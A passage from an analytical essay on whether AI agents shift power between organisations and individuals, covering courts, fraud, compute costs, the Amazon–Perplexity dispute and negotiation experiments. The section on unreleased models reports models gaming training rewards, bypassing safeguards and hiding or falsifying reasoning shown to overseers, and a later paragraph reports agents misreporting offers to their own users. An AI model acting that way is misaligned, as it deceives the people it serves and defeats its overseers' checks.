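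These results count against the idea that thousands of agents will form an effective coalition within moments. If sixteen agents can each leave most of the work to the others, ten thousand would need rules and probably someone in charge. But the agents in the shared-budget test had messages and job controls, not the prices Krier relies on, so it does not test his proposal directly.

The study is only indirect evidence about organisations and individuals, because all its users were on an equal footing and none of them dealt with a company. It also did not compare them with people who had no agents, so it cannot show that anyone is worse off with an agent than without one. It does point to a possible advantage for organisations, since a company can put all its agents under one coordinator while its customers act separately. The coordinator in the tests had no interests of its own, but a company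 that ran one agent for all its users would. If a company ran it, the arrangement that did best in the tests would therefore resemble the platform agent that Kapoor and colleagues want to avoid. A tenants' union or consumer association could run a coordinator with fewer conflicts of interest, provided that companies had to deal with it.

### Courts, banks and other bottlenecks

Whether a company must deal with such a coordinator is a legal question. Some writers think the balance of power will depend mostly on questions like this. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (a co-author of the agent-advocate proposal) gave the fullest account of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades.

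They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building useful products, and the slow change in how people and organisations work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and reorganised the work, and the gains took nearly 40 years to appear in productivity statistics. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but its use accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Testing and regulation slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

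On this account a more capable agent has more power only if somebody gives it access to money, records or decisions. In fraud, for example, a model writing a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where the attack arrives, in email filters, browser warnings and account security. They also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They discount tests in which people had little to lose, such as a £20 bonus they were persuaded to give to charity. If they are right, a fraud ring using agents will still find more victims because it can make many more calls, even if each call is not meaningfully more persuasive than a trained person's.

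How hard a bank works to protect those victims depends on who bears the loss. Suppose a bank spends £1,000 checking 500 suspicious payments, at £2 each, and stops one £3,000 fraud. The bank is £1,000 worse off for checking if the customer would have borne the loss, but £2,000 better off if the law would have made it refund the customer. Narayanan and Kapoor make the general point about safety in mining, food and aviation, where companies stopped cutting corners once regulators made them pay for the harm.

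Curl and colleagues apply the same reasoning to law and reach a less optimistic conclusion than the $260 lawyer might suggest. They distinguish legal outputs, such as motions and contracts, from the outcomes that clients want. If both sides can produce ten times as many motions, neither may be any closer to winning, as in the proportional contest described earlier. They cite discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Digital search could have made discovery cheap, but the number of documents grew enormously, and each side could raise the other's costs by demanding too much or by burying the useful pages. One association of defence lawyers estimated that parties hand over more than a thousand pages for each page shown at trial.

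Rules about who may give legal advice also limit what people get from agents. New York has a tick-box form for answering a debt lawsuit, but one of the boxes concerns "laches", the defence that a claimant waited too long to sue. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form. A federal judge protected them from the state's ban on unlicensed legal practice, but an appeals court then removed the protection. It is unclear whether a company would break the law if its agent gave the same explanation.

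If a court's judges can decide 1,000 cases a year and agents raise new filings from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, the backlog after three years is 3,000 cases, and a new case waits about three years for a decision. Curl and colleagues expect that some plaintiffs would accept worse settlements rather than wait. Such a delay favours repeat players, because a letting firm can wait three years for $2,000 more easily than a tenant who needs the money for the next deposit.

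Courts and legislatures can respond in other ways. Abramowicz (2026) argues that American procedure already depends on how much legal work costs, and that judges should say so openly and let more cases go to trial if the work gets cheaper. Curl and colleagues compare two states that both relaxed their rules on who may own and run legal businesses. Arizona kept its reform, and the number of approved businesses grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah raised its requirements, and its number fell from 39 to 11. Because both states had access to the same AI, the difference shows how strongly rules affect the supply of legal services, but the counts don't measure whether clients got better results.

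Identity checks could have a similar effect on public debate, where a company with 10,000 agents might otherwise pass for 10,000 citizens. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes two approaches. Websites can require users to log in, but one person can still run many agents from a single account. Alternatively, people can prove that they are unique human beings, for example with a fingerprint or iris scan, but this would work only if most people signed up. It would also make it easier to find out who said what, which is a serious drawback for a journalist's source.

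Narayanan and Kapoor still list inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power among AI's likely harms, because they expect people and organisations to use AI to pursue the interests they already have. They leave out military AI, which involves classified capabilities. Intelligence work is similarly secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to check.

### If agents improve faster than institutions

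Some of the early evidence for slow change is now dated. In a 2025 discussion published by O'Reilly, Narayanan noted that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users, and fewer than 7 per cent of paying ones, had been using its more capable reasoning models on a given day. Since then, agents have become a consumer product. A 2026 post in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter Narayanan co-writes, accepts that there is mounting evidence of agents working almost unaided on certain tasks for very long periods.

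When the argument of AI as Normal Technology was restated in September 2025, its main reply to faster progress was that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. A better agent doesn't give a court more judges, for example. In that sense faster agents make institutions more important, because they become the scarcest part of the process. But faster agents also leave institutions less time to adapt. At the pace METR measured, the length of task that agents can handle would grow about a hundredfold during a two-year court reform.

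Critics doubt that change will be slow. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, the first being that advanced AI will take a long time to spread. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that even if the effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

Differences in how fast groups adopt agents may affect the balance of power more than the average speed of adoption. A hospital, bank or court has to test a new system, train its staff and satisfy a regulator. A fraud ring does none of this, and a private person can start using an agent in an afternoon. The constraints that Narayanan and Kapoor describe therefore mainly slow the institutions that are supposed to protect people, and slow attackers much less. Narayanan and Kapoor see part of this danger. They say fast adoption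 in high-stakes work could outpace regulators, though they wrote in 2025 that they had seen no example of it. If a bank took three years to approve agents for spotting fraud and criminals adopted agents in three weeks, that would fit their account of slow institutions, but the bank's customers would still be worse off.

### Predictions for five kinds of contest

Few of the writers discuss all five kinds of contest in the table, so some entries extend their reasoning to cases they leave out.

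| Contest | If agents widen the gap | If agents narrow the gap | If institutions decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargains | Companies' better agents take more of each deal, and manipulative sales tactics spread. | Customers' agents compare, switch and bargain in groups, so ordinary customers pay less. | Results depend on whether platforms must admit customers' agents and which sales tactics the law allows. |
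| Courts | Organisations bring many more claims than people can answer. | People who had no lawyer bring and defend claims that they used to give up. | Both sides file more and judges fall behind, unless procedure and the rules on legal advice change. |
| Fraud | Fraud rings reach more people and learn faster from each attempt. | Personal agents check callers, messages and payments before the user acts. | Losses follow the quality of bank checks and filters, and who has to refund the victim. |
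| Surveillance | Agencies and companies examine records that they never had the staff to read. | Personal agents block commercial tracking, but do little against a state that can demand the data. | Legal limits on access to data matter most, and work less well in secret. |
| Public debate | Swarms flood consultations and tailor propaganda to each reader. | Citizens' groups draft proposals and run campaigns that once needed paid staff. | Identity checks determine how many voices one actor can have, and persuasion improves only modestly. |

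## Whether individuals get agents as good as those of organisations

A person can match an organisation's agent only if they can afford a good one, and the price of AI work is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the price of a $50,000 car would fall to $296 in two years.

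The estimate comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each one, Epoch AI worked out the cheapest way to reach a fixed score at different dates. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents. That 750-fold drop in price was much faster than the average fall of about 47 per cent a quarter given in the full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026).

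Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one analysis in which prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on how good the model had to be. In another analysis it cites, prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.23-fold on a second set. Exam questions also differ greatly from tasks such as disputing a phone bill, so 13-fold is only a rough guide to what people will pay for everyday help.

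### Cheap tasks and open-ended tasks

Suppose an agent needs $5 worth of computing to win back a tenant's deposit by reading the lease, comparing photographs and writing a few letters. If the price of computing falls 13-fold a year, the same work costs 38 cents after one year and 3 cents after two. The letting firm's costs fall just as fast, but this helps it little, because once both agents have read every page and made every sound argument, neither side gains from buying more computing.

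OpenAI sold its first ChatGPT subscription for $20 a month in 2023 and added a $200 plan in late 2024, so a subscriber spends $240 or $2,400 a year. A company with 100,000 customers and a $1 million budget for agents spends over 400 times as much as someone on the $200 plan, but only $10 per customer. If the company spread the money evenly, most customers with a subscription could outspend it on their own case. However, it can instead handle routine complaints for a few cents each and spend $10,000 on the one that might set a precedent.

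Other tasks have no natural end. In the hacking exercises described earlier, extra computing kept helping, so an intruder who can pay for more of it can expect to find more ways in. As in the proportional contest, a price cut doesn't change the ratio between the amounts of computing the intruder and the household can buy.

On a task like this, a larger budget works as a head start. If a certain level of performance costs 100 times what a person can pay, the person has to wait *t* years until the price has fallen 100-fold:

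13ᵗ = 100, so *t* = log 100 / log 13 ≈ 1.8 years

The wait is almost four years at the slowest of the yearly rates above and eight months at the fastest. By then the organisation's budget buys something better, so the person is still about as far behind. The calculation assumes that more money always buys more performance, which is false once the organisation has the best model on sale and has run it for as long as it helps. A lag of 1.8 years would probably not matter in a deposit dispute if agents could already handle such disputes 1.8 years ago, but it could matter a lot to someone whose home network is under attack.

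The supply of computing also limits how many agents can run at once. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they all ran on cheap models. If these ran day and night and people shared them equally, everyone on Earth would get about six hours of agent work a day, far more than most people need for their disputes. In practice, agents will go to whoever pays for them, and when capacity is short, a company that can keep a hundred agents profitably busy all day will usually outbid a household, especially for the better models.

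### Models that outsiders cannot use

A subscriber gets an agent about as good as a company's only if developers sell their best models to everyone. Open-weight models set a minimum for the quality available to individuals, since no company can withdraw them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less on several benchmarks. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months for the length of tasks agents can handle applied to both kinds of model, an agent a year behind could handle tasks only about a tenth as long.

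That comparison covers models that outsiders can test. On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios reported on models they can't test, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies said that both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. These sources are anonymous, but some of the models' results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

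Developers have serious safety reasons for holding such models back. They train the models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its attempts pass tests. More capable models get better at collecting the reward without doing what the developers intended, which can include bypassing safeguards. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version for the people checking. Unreleased models also caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

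A private person gains little from a highly capable agent that might deceive them. Releasing the model to everyone would also give it to fraud rings, and a pensioner who had it might still be worse off than if neither they nor the fraudsters did. Public models can already handle many disputes, and in those cases individuals lose little if a stronger model is withheld, which may also protect them.

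Insurers, letting firms and most government offices don't get these models either, so secrecy creates a gap between a few AI companies and everybody else. It could also widen the older gap between organisations and individuals. One idea Mills describes is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. A large insurer could probably buy such a product long before a policyholder could.

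Safety is also a clearer reason for a company to withhold a model from the public than to use it internally. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself. If an AI company used an unreleased model to plan its lobbying or to fight its customers in court, weaker agents would make the customers no safer. Some of the insiders want to stop training new models altogether. Unlike reserving future models for internal use, that would at least keep the companies' lead over everyone else from growing.

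### Whose interests the agent serves

An agent can be cheap and capable and still work against its user. Suppose two kettles are equally good. One costs $30 and earns the shop $3. The other costs $36 and earns the shop $5, plus $2 that the manufacturer pays for a prominent place in the results. An agent that serves the buyer would pick the first, but one that serves the shop would pick the second, which earns the shop $4 more. The buyer would then pay an extra $6 without seeing a bad product or a false statement.

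Amazon has a large interest of this kind. It earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, and an outside agent can skip the advertisements. Amazon also has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and has tested a feature called Buy For Me, which lets customers order from other companies' websites without leaving Amazon's app. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that Amazon restricted bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in August 2025, while it was developing such tools. Amazon therefore has a reason to want Rufus to steer customers towards more expensive products, though none of this proves that Rufus does so.

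Another company's agent may not be independent either, because its maker may have ties to a seller. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* describes a partnership the two companies announced in February 2026, which included a $50 billion investment by Amazon. The partnership doesn't necessarily change which kettle ChatGPT recommends to a shopper, but the shopper has no easy way to check.

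A user who finds out about a biased or costly recommendation may have little recourse. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the terms of 86 generative AI tools. Of these, 51 per cent send disputes to private arbitration instead of a court, and 47 per cent bar users from class actions, in which many people sue together. An earlier survey of online terms in other industries found higher figures, 66 and 65 per cent. Most of the AI terms also require users to bring disputes where the provider is based, exclude claims that the provider was careless, and cap damages.

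Suppose a fault in an agent costs 50,000 users $40 each. The total loss is $2 million, but hardly anyone will spend a day and a filing fee to recover $40. A class action could combine these one-shotters into a single party with enough at stake to hire a good lawyer, which is close to what Galanter recommended. If a clause rules out class actions, each user has to bring a separate claim, and most won't.

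Most of the other obligations are owed by the user to the provider. In nearly all of the terms, users promise to compensate the provider for certain legal losses, for example if material they submitted infringes someone's copyright. Most providers also take a licence to reuse whatever the user submits, which for an agent could include a lease, a medical bill or a draft complaint. Most can change the terms at any time, so even a user who read everything before signing up could later be subject to different rules. Few users read the terms, and Newman and Sawicki cite a study in which 0.2 per cent of internet users clicked through to them.

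These figures cover all kinds of generative AI tools, and some courts may refuse to enforce the harsher clauses. Newman and Sawicki point out that an unenforceable clause can still deter complaints from people who believe it is binding. They therefore want lawmakers to void some of the one-sided terms and penalise companies that use several of them together.

### How platforms keep outside agents out

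A loyal agent still needs access to the websites where its user has accounts. For years, sites controlled automated visitors mainly with robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site bots should avoid. Compliance is voluntary, so sites also looked for signs of automation, such as a suspicious network address or page requests too fast for a human reader. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* describes how newer agents get past these checks by operating an ordinary browser in which the user has already logged in. Sites then improve their detection and developers find ways around it, so both sides keep spending money without making shoppers better off.

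When the technology fails, sites turn to the law, which in the United States gives them three main options. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, written against hackers, prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. Contract law lets a site enforce terms that ban bots. An old doctrine called trespass to chattels lets a site sue over interference with its equipment. In 2000 a court used that doctrine to stop an auction-comparison service's bot, which generated about 1.5 per cent of eBay's daily traffic. California's Supreme Court limited the doctrine in 2003, when it rejected Intel's claim against a man who had emailed tens of thousands of its employees, because he had not damaged or impaired the company's computers.

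All three options date from before users had agents. Bots then mostly harvested data for the companies that ran them, whereas a shopper's agent might do only what the shopper could do by hand. Existing law barely distinguishes between the two.

### Amazon against Perplexity

The most important test so far is Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for its user. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity had once run Amazon accounts itself, which made it harder for customers to return goods, and had agreed to stop. Amazon then found Comet's assistant logging in to customers' own accounts in August 2025. Perplexity replied publicly that Amazon wanted to choose its customers' helpers. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Cries Foul Over Perplexity's Shady Tactics in AI Shopping* quotes Perplexity comparing Amazon to a store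 that only lets people hire "a personal shopper who works for the store".

Amazon sued within days. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred the assistant from password-protected parts of Amazon's site. In her words, quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*, Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this reading, a site can block any agent, even one the customer has authorised. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon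 for Now* (2026).

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit vacated the order. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the reasoning. The browser on the user's computer fetches a page from Amazon, and the assistant sends screenshots of that page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, the judges held that it is the user who gains access, with the assistant's help. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* notes that civil-liberties groups had urged the court to reject that reading.

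Amazon called Comet "uniquely reckless" in a filing that asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes a warning in the August opinion that a ban "would impair consumer choice".

The ruling covers only anti-hacking law. The judges left other claims open, including those for trespass and other harm to Amazon's business. The ruling also depends on how Comet works, and a court might rule differently on an agent that runs on its maker's servers and connects to Amazon from there. The decision therefore favours agents that run on the user's own machine, which Kapoor and colleagues had recommended for privacy.

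Amazon soon changed its approach. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint in which it relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). This is the latest public stage of the case. The evening before the filing, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Shoppers who sent Muse to the site saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

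That wording could leave users exposed, because if the user is the one who gains access, the user may also be the one who breaks the contract. Amazon could then close the account, and losing years of purchases and an unused gift balance would hurt the customer more than losing one user would hurt Perplexity. The August ruling removes one legal means of stopping agents, but it doesn't require Amazon to let any agent in, and Amazon can still block them by technical means.

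Some of Amazon's objections would apply even if it sold no advertising. It says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse keeps them in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. Amazon also compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits an AI company that takes orders through its own accounts, as Amazon says Perplexity once did. It fits less well when an agent works inside a customer's account and does only what that customer asks.

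### What could give people better access

A legal duty of loyalty would address the kettle problem. Lawyers and trustees already have such a duty. They must put the client's interests first, disclose conflicts and usually hand over any secret commission. If the provider of a shopping agent had the same duty, it could not take the manufacturer's $2 without telling the buyer and getting consent. It might also owe the buyer $6 if the agent chose the more expensive kettle.

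Breaches of a duty of loyalty would be hard for individual users to prove. Suppose that commissions make an agent choose the sponsored product in 55 purchases out of 100 instead of 50. Someone who buys 20 things a year ends up with one extra sponsored product on average and can't tell that from chance. A regulator could run 10,000 test purchases with the commission and 10,000 without it, and would find about 500 more sponsored choices with the commission, seven times the typical chance variation. The duty would therefore need a public body to test agents. It would also need limits on clauses that block class actions, or users could rarely enforce it themselves.

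A strict duty might hurt the people it is meant to help. Advertising can pay for an agent that poorer users get free, and a rule against all conflicts of interest could end that. Requiring disclosure instead would let such agents stay free, but it would work only if people read the disclosures. A middle course would allow advertising next to an agent's answers but forbid it from influencing the agent's choices.

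If an agent is already loyal to its user, a right to connect it to sites is the more useful remedy. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* bases this right on ordinary delegation. A friend sent to collect someone's parcel doesn't need a separate right to it, and an agent likewise uses a permission its user already has. Amazon, like the paper, wants agents to identify themselves. But agents that do so are the easiest to block, so without a right of access, honest agents would be shut out first while those that imitate human visitors remained.

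A right to connect would not stop a platform from recovering lost advertising revenue in other ways, such as charging agents a fee or charging sellers more. Customers might still gain overall if their agents found cheaper goods, but nobody can predict how much of the gain they would keep. The right also wouldn't help a person whose opponent isn't a platform, such as someone facing a debt collector in court.

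Public funding could reach some of those people, and falling prices would make it more affordable. If the computing for a deposit dispute costs $5, a government would pay $5 million for a million disputes. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of price decline, the same computing would cost less than $400,000 a year later, although the staff who check the agents' work would cost as much as before. When the dispute is with the government itself, the funder should not control the agent. A benefits office that ran claimants' agents would be advising both sides of an appeal, and it would see what claimants had told their agents. An independent body, similar to a public defender's office, could avoid this.

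Governments can afford to provide an agent good enough for a fixed task, but in an open-ended contest they can't promise everyone an agent as good as the opponent's, because the opponent can always spend more. Public money would therefore be most effective on jobs such as benefit claims, deposit disputes and simple court defences, where a competent agent can do nearly everything worth doing.

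## Whether the side with the better agent gets the better deal

A competent agent may be enough to fill in a benefit claim, but the result of a negotiation also depends on the other side's agent. The best evidence involving real people and goods comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long classifieds market that the company ran among its staff in San Francisco.

### A market run by agents

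In December 2025 Anthropic's model Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each. It asked what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the messaging service Slack. Nobody could step in once trading had begun, and one employee bought the exact snowboard he already owned.

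Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead, and participants did not know that the models differed. One of the all-Opus runs was the real market, in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met to hand over the goods.

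People represented by Opus made about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. Using the 161 items that sold in at least two runs, Anthropic estimated that Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less. These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12 and the mean about $20. One broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. The agents chose whom to deal with, so the estimates may partly reflect skill at finding keen buyers as well as at haggling, but the user benefits from both.

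The people who got worse deals did not notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06, even after Anthropic had shown them the results of all four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance could easily produce that split, though a survey this small could also miss a modest preference. Customers normally leave when a product is bad, but someone who can't tell that an agent bargains badly has no reason to.

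These results come from volunteers who work together, and may not apply as well to other markets. One participant told Claude that he wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice, "not a haggler". A car dealer's agent would have no such instruction, so a weak agent might cost its user more against a dealer than it did here. Second-hand goods also have no posted price, which leaves far more room for bargaining than there is over groceries, so the results probably apply best to used cars, rents, repairs and freelance fees, and much less to supermarkets. Everyone in the market was a private person trading a handful of things, so the results don't show what happens when one side is a company. Anthropic also sells both models, which gives it an interest in finding that the more expensive one bargains better, although it published the design and the statistics behind the claim.

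### Sellers' agents and buyers' agents

An earlier experiment, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), suggested that the seller's choice of agent matters more than the buyer's. If both mattered equally, companies would gain only from having better agents than their customers. In the experiment, nine models bargained with each other over electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. Every dollar the buyer saved was a dollar less for the seller. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are now badly out of date, so the sizes of the gaps between their results are mostly of historical interest.

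The researchers kept GPT-3.5 on one side and changed the model on the other. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across selling models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, and by 2.6 points across buying models when it was the seller. On a $1,000 laptop, the choice of agent would make a difference of up to $149 for the seller and $26 for the buyer. The company is the seller in most consumer deals, so it would have nearly six times as much to gain from choosing a good agent. It could also spread the cost of a better agent over thousands of sales.

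Part of this asymmetry probably comes from the retail price. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer got only about 6 per cent off, so a weaker buyer could pay only slightly over 6 per cent more before reaching the full price. Weak buyers paid 1 to 2 per cent more than DeepSeek-R1 did. Weak sellers could lose much more, and took in 7 to 14 per cent less. A posted price can therefore protect a customer with a weak agent. *Project Deal* had no posted prices, and the better model was worth almost the same to buyers as to sellers.

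The asymmetry also works against companies when an individual is selling. Someone trading in an old car or negotiating a freelance fee would have more to gain from a good agent, and more to lose from a bad one, than the company would.

### When both agents are strong

As good agents get cheaper, both sides may end up with equally strong ones, but they won't necessarily split the gains evenly. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models released in 2025 negotiate 15,000 times, with every model buying from and selling to every other. They measured each side's share of the bargaining range, which runs from the least the seller would accept to the most the buyer would pay.

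OpenAI's o3 did best as both buyer and seller. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash kept just 12 per cent of the range when it bought from o3. When DeepSeek-V3 played both sides, the seller got 52 per cent, compared with 68 per cent when o3 did. So if both sides had switched from DeepSeek-V3 to o3, the buyer would have been worse off even though the agents were still equally good. The reason seems to be that o3 opened at about three times the seller's cost, while the other models opened at about twice.

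It is less clear that sellers have a general advantage. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), 12 of 13 models captured more as sellers than as buyers. But *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), which ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, found that which side did better depended on who made the model. When a model faced itself, the buyer's average share was 40 per cent with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models.

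Stronger models avoid most of the worst mistakes. When Liang and Xu tested models against copies of themselves, one side accepted a contract that would lose it money in 19.2 per cent of negotiations between the weakest models, 0.6 per cent between mid-range models, and none between the strongest. When the strongest models of different companies negotiated with each other, one side accepted such a contract in three of 1,440 negotiations, each time with Alibaba's model as the seller. Avoiding these contracts matters more to an individual than to a company, which can absorb an occasional loss. A household that replaces a poor agent with a good one therefore gains some protection, even if its opponent upgrades too.

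Differences in how the two sides split the gains were more persistent. When GPT-5.2 negotiated against the smaller GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 52 per cent of the gains with the stronger model and 35 per cent with the weaker one. The dollar value of that 17-point difference depends on how much room there is to bargain. If a buyer would pay up to $22,000 for a used car and the seller would accept $18,000, the difference is worth $680. If a shop can take only $20 off the price of a new phone, it is worth $3.40.

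Newer models also differ in how well they bargain. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated business for a year, which included haggling with suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81 per cent of the bargaining range on average and Kimi K2.6 kept 60 per cent. When the agents bought the same item from the same honest supplier again, 16 of the 18 tended to pay more. Running an agent for a long time therefore does not by itself give it the repeat player's skill that Galanter described.

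When agents come from different companies, the more capable one does not reliably get the better deal. Qwen3-Max, a highly capable model, kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google. A customer who pays for the top-ranked agent may therefore still get a weak negotiator.

Liang and Xu found that patience mattered more than the choice of model in their tests. They gave each agent a figure for how much of a deal's value would remain after another round of talks. In the matches between OpenAI's models, when the buyer lost 10 per cent of the value per round and the seller lost 60 per cent, the more patient buyer got about 67 per cent. With those figures reversed, the buyer got about 26 per cent. One-shotters who need money right away have long had this problem, and a clever agent doesn't make their need less urgent.

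Agents could ease this problem for two reasons. First, the agents in these tests did not fully press their advantage. In theory an impatient buyer facing a patient seller should have got about 13 per cent, but in the matches where a model faced itself such buyers got 40 per cent. Second, a user can tell an agent to bargain as if there were no hurry. Liang and Xu found that choosing this setting well raised the user's earnings. However, each agent in their tests was told how patient the other was, and a real landlord might not believe a tenant's agent that claims to be in no hurry.

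### What the person behind the agent adds

In *Project Deal*, how people instructed their agents made little difference, which is close to what we would expect if only the model mattered. People who asked for aggressive bargaining sold their things for about $6 more, but they had also asked for higher prices to begin with, and the effect nearly disappeared once Anthropic controlled for that.

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), by contrast, Imas, Lee and Misra found that better models made "not much of a difference". Participants wrote a playbook for an agent that would buy or sell a 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller's trade-in value was $4,000 below the price the buyer would pay a dealer. Participants could test the playbook as often as they liked, and a better deal earned them a bigger bonus. Their personal characteristics explained about 17 per cent of the differences in results, although the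 agents never saw those characteristics and everyone had the same goal. The paper also reports that results varied at least as much among people who used agents as among people who haggled for themselves.

The two findings may be compatible, because a short interview in which someone asks for tough tactics is a much weaker intervention than a playbook refined over many trial runs. Organisations have more reason than individuals to refine a playbook, since they can reuse it more often. A car dealership could spend a month on its agent's instructions and then use them for every car on the lot, while a customer who buys a car every eight years might spend ten minutes on theirs. The dealership could therefore have the better agent even if both sides use the same model.

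A customer can give a negotiation their full attention, but a company can't afford to have a person do that for every sale. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight recent models. In some, an agent had only written instructions, and in others it could also consult a user, simulated by another model. Agents that could consult a user earned 13.7 per cent more on average. A conversation at the start was enough to produce about half of that gain. There was no gain when the user only gave replies like "I'll leave it to you".

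A 14 per cent gain is worth the effort of supervising the agent when buying a car, but not when negotiating a phone bill. The benefit may also shrink as models improve. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the newest, earned only 1.7 per cent more with a user, a difference that could be due to chance. In 14.3 per cent of games, the agent also misled or pressured its own user, for example by reporting an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48.

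All of these experiments predate the leading models of the end of 2026. Their results consistently show that the choice of agent can noticeably change a price, but differ on how much of the effect comes from the model and how much from the instructions. Hardly any of the experiments involved a real company on one side and a real customer on the other.

### Prices set with personal data

Most shops don't haggle, but a company with enough data can still charge different people different prices. This is called personalised pricing. The seller gathers data such as location, past purchases and browsing history, estimates how much a customer would pay, and adjusts the price, the discount or the order in which products appear. It differs from dynamic pricing, which responds to demand, as when an airline raises fares for everyone as a flight fills up.

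For example, a shop might buy suitcases for $60 each and have three customers. Ana would pay up to $90, Ben up to $120 and Carla up to $160. If everyone must pay the same price, the shop makes the most profit by charging $120. Ana doesn't buy a suitcase, Ben pays the most he was willing to pay, and Carla pays $40 less than her limit. If the shop knew each customer's limit, it could charge each of them exactly that much.

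In practice, estimates are rougher. If they can be wrong by up to $10 in either direction, the shop can charge $10 less than each estimate and still be sure of making every sale. The third column of prices below shows what the customers would then pay on average.

| | One price for all | Exact estimates | Rough estimates | Rough estimates, with a rival shop charging $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
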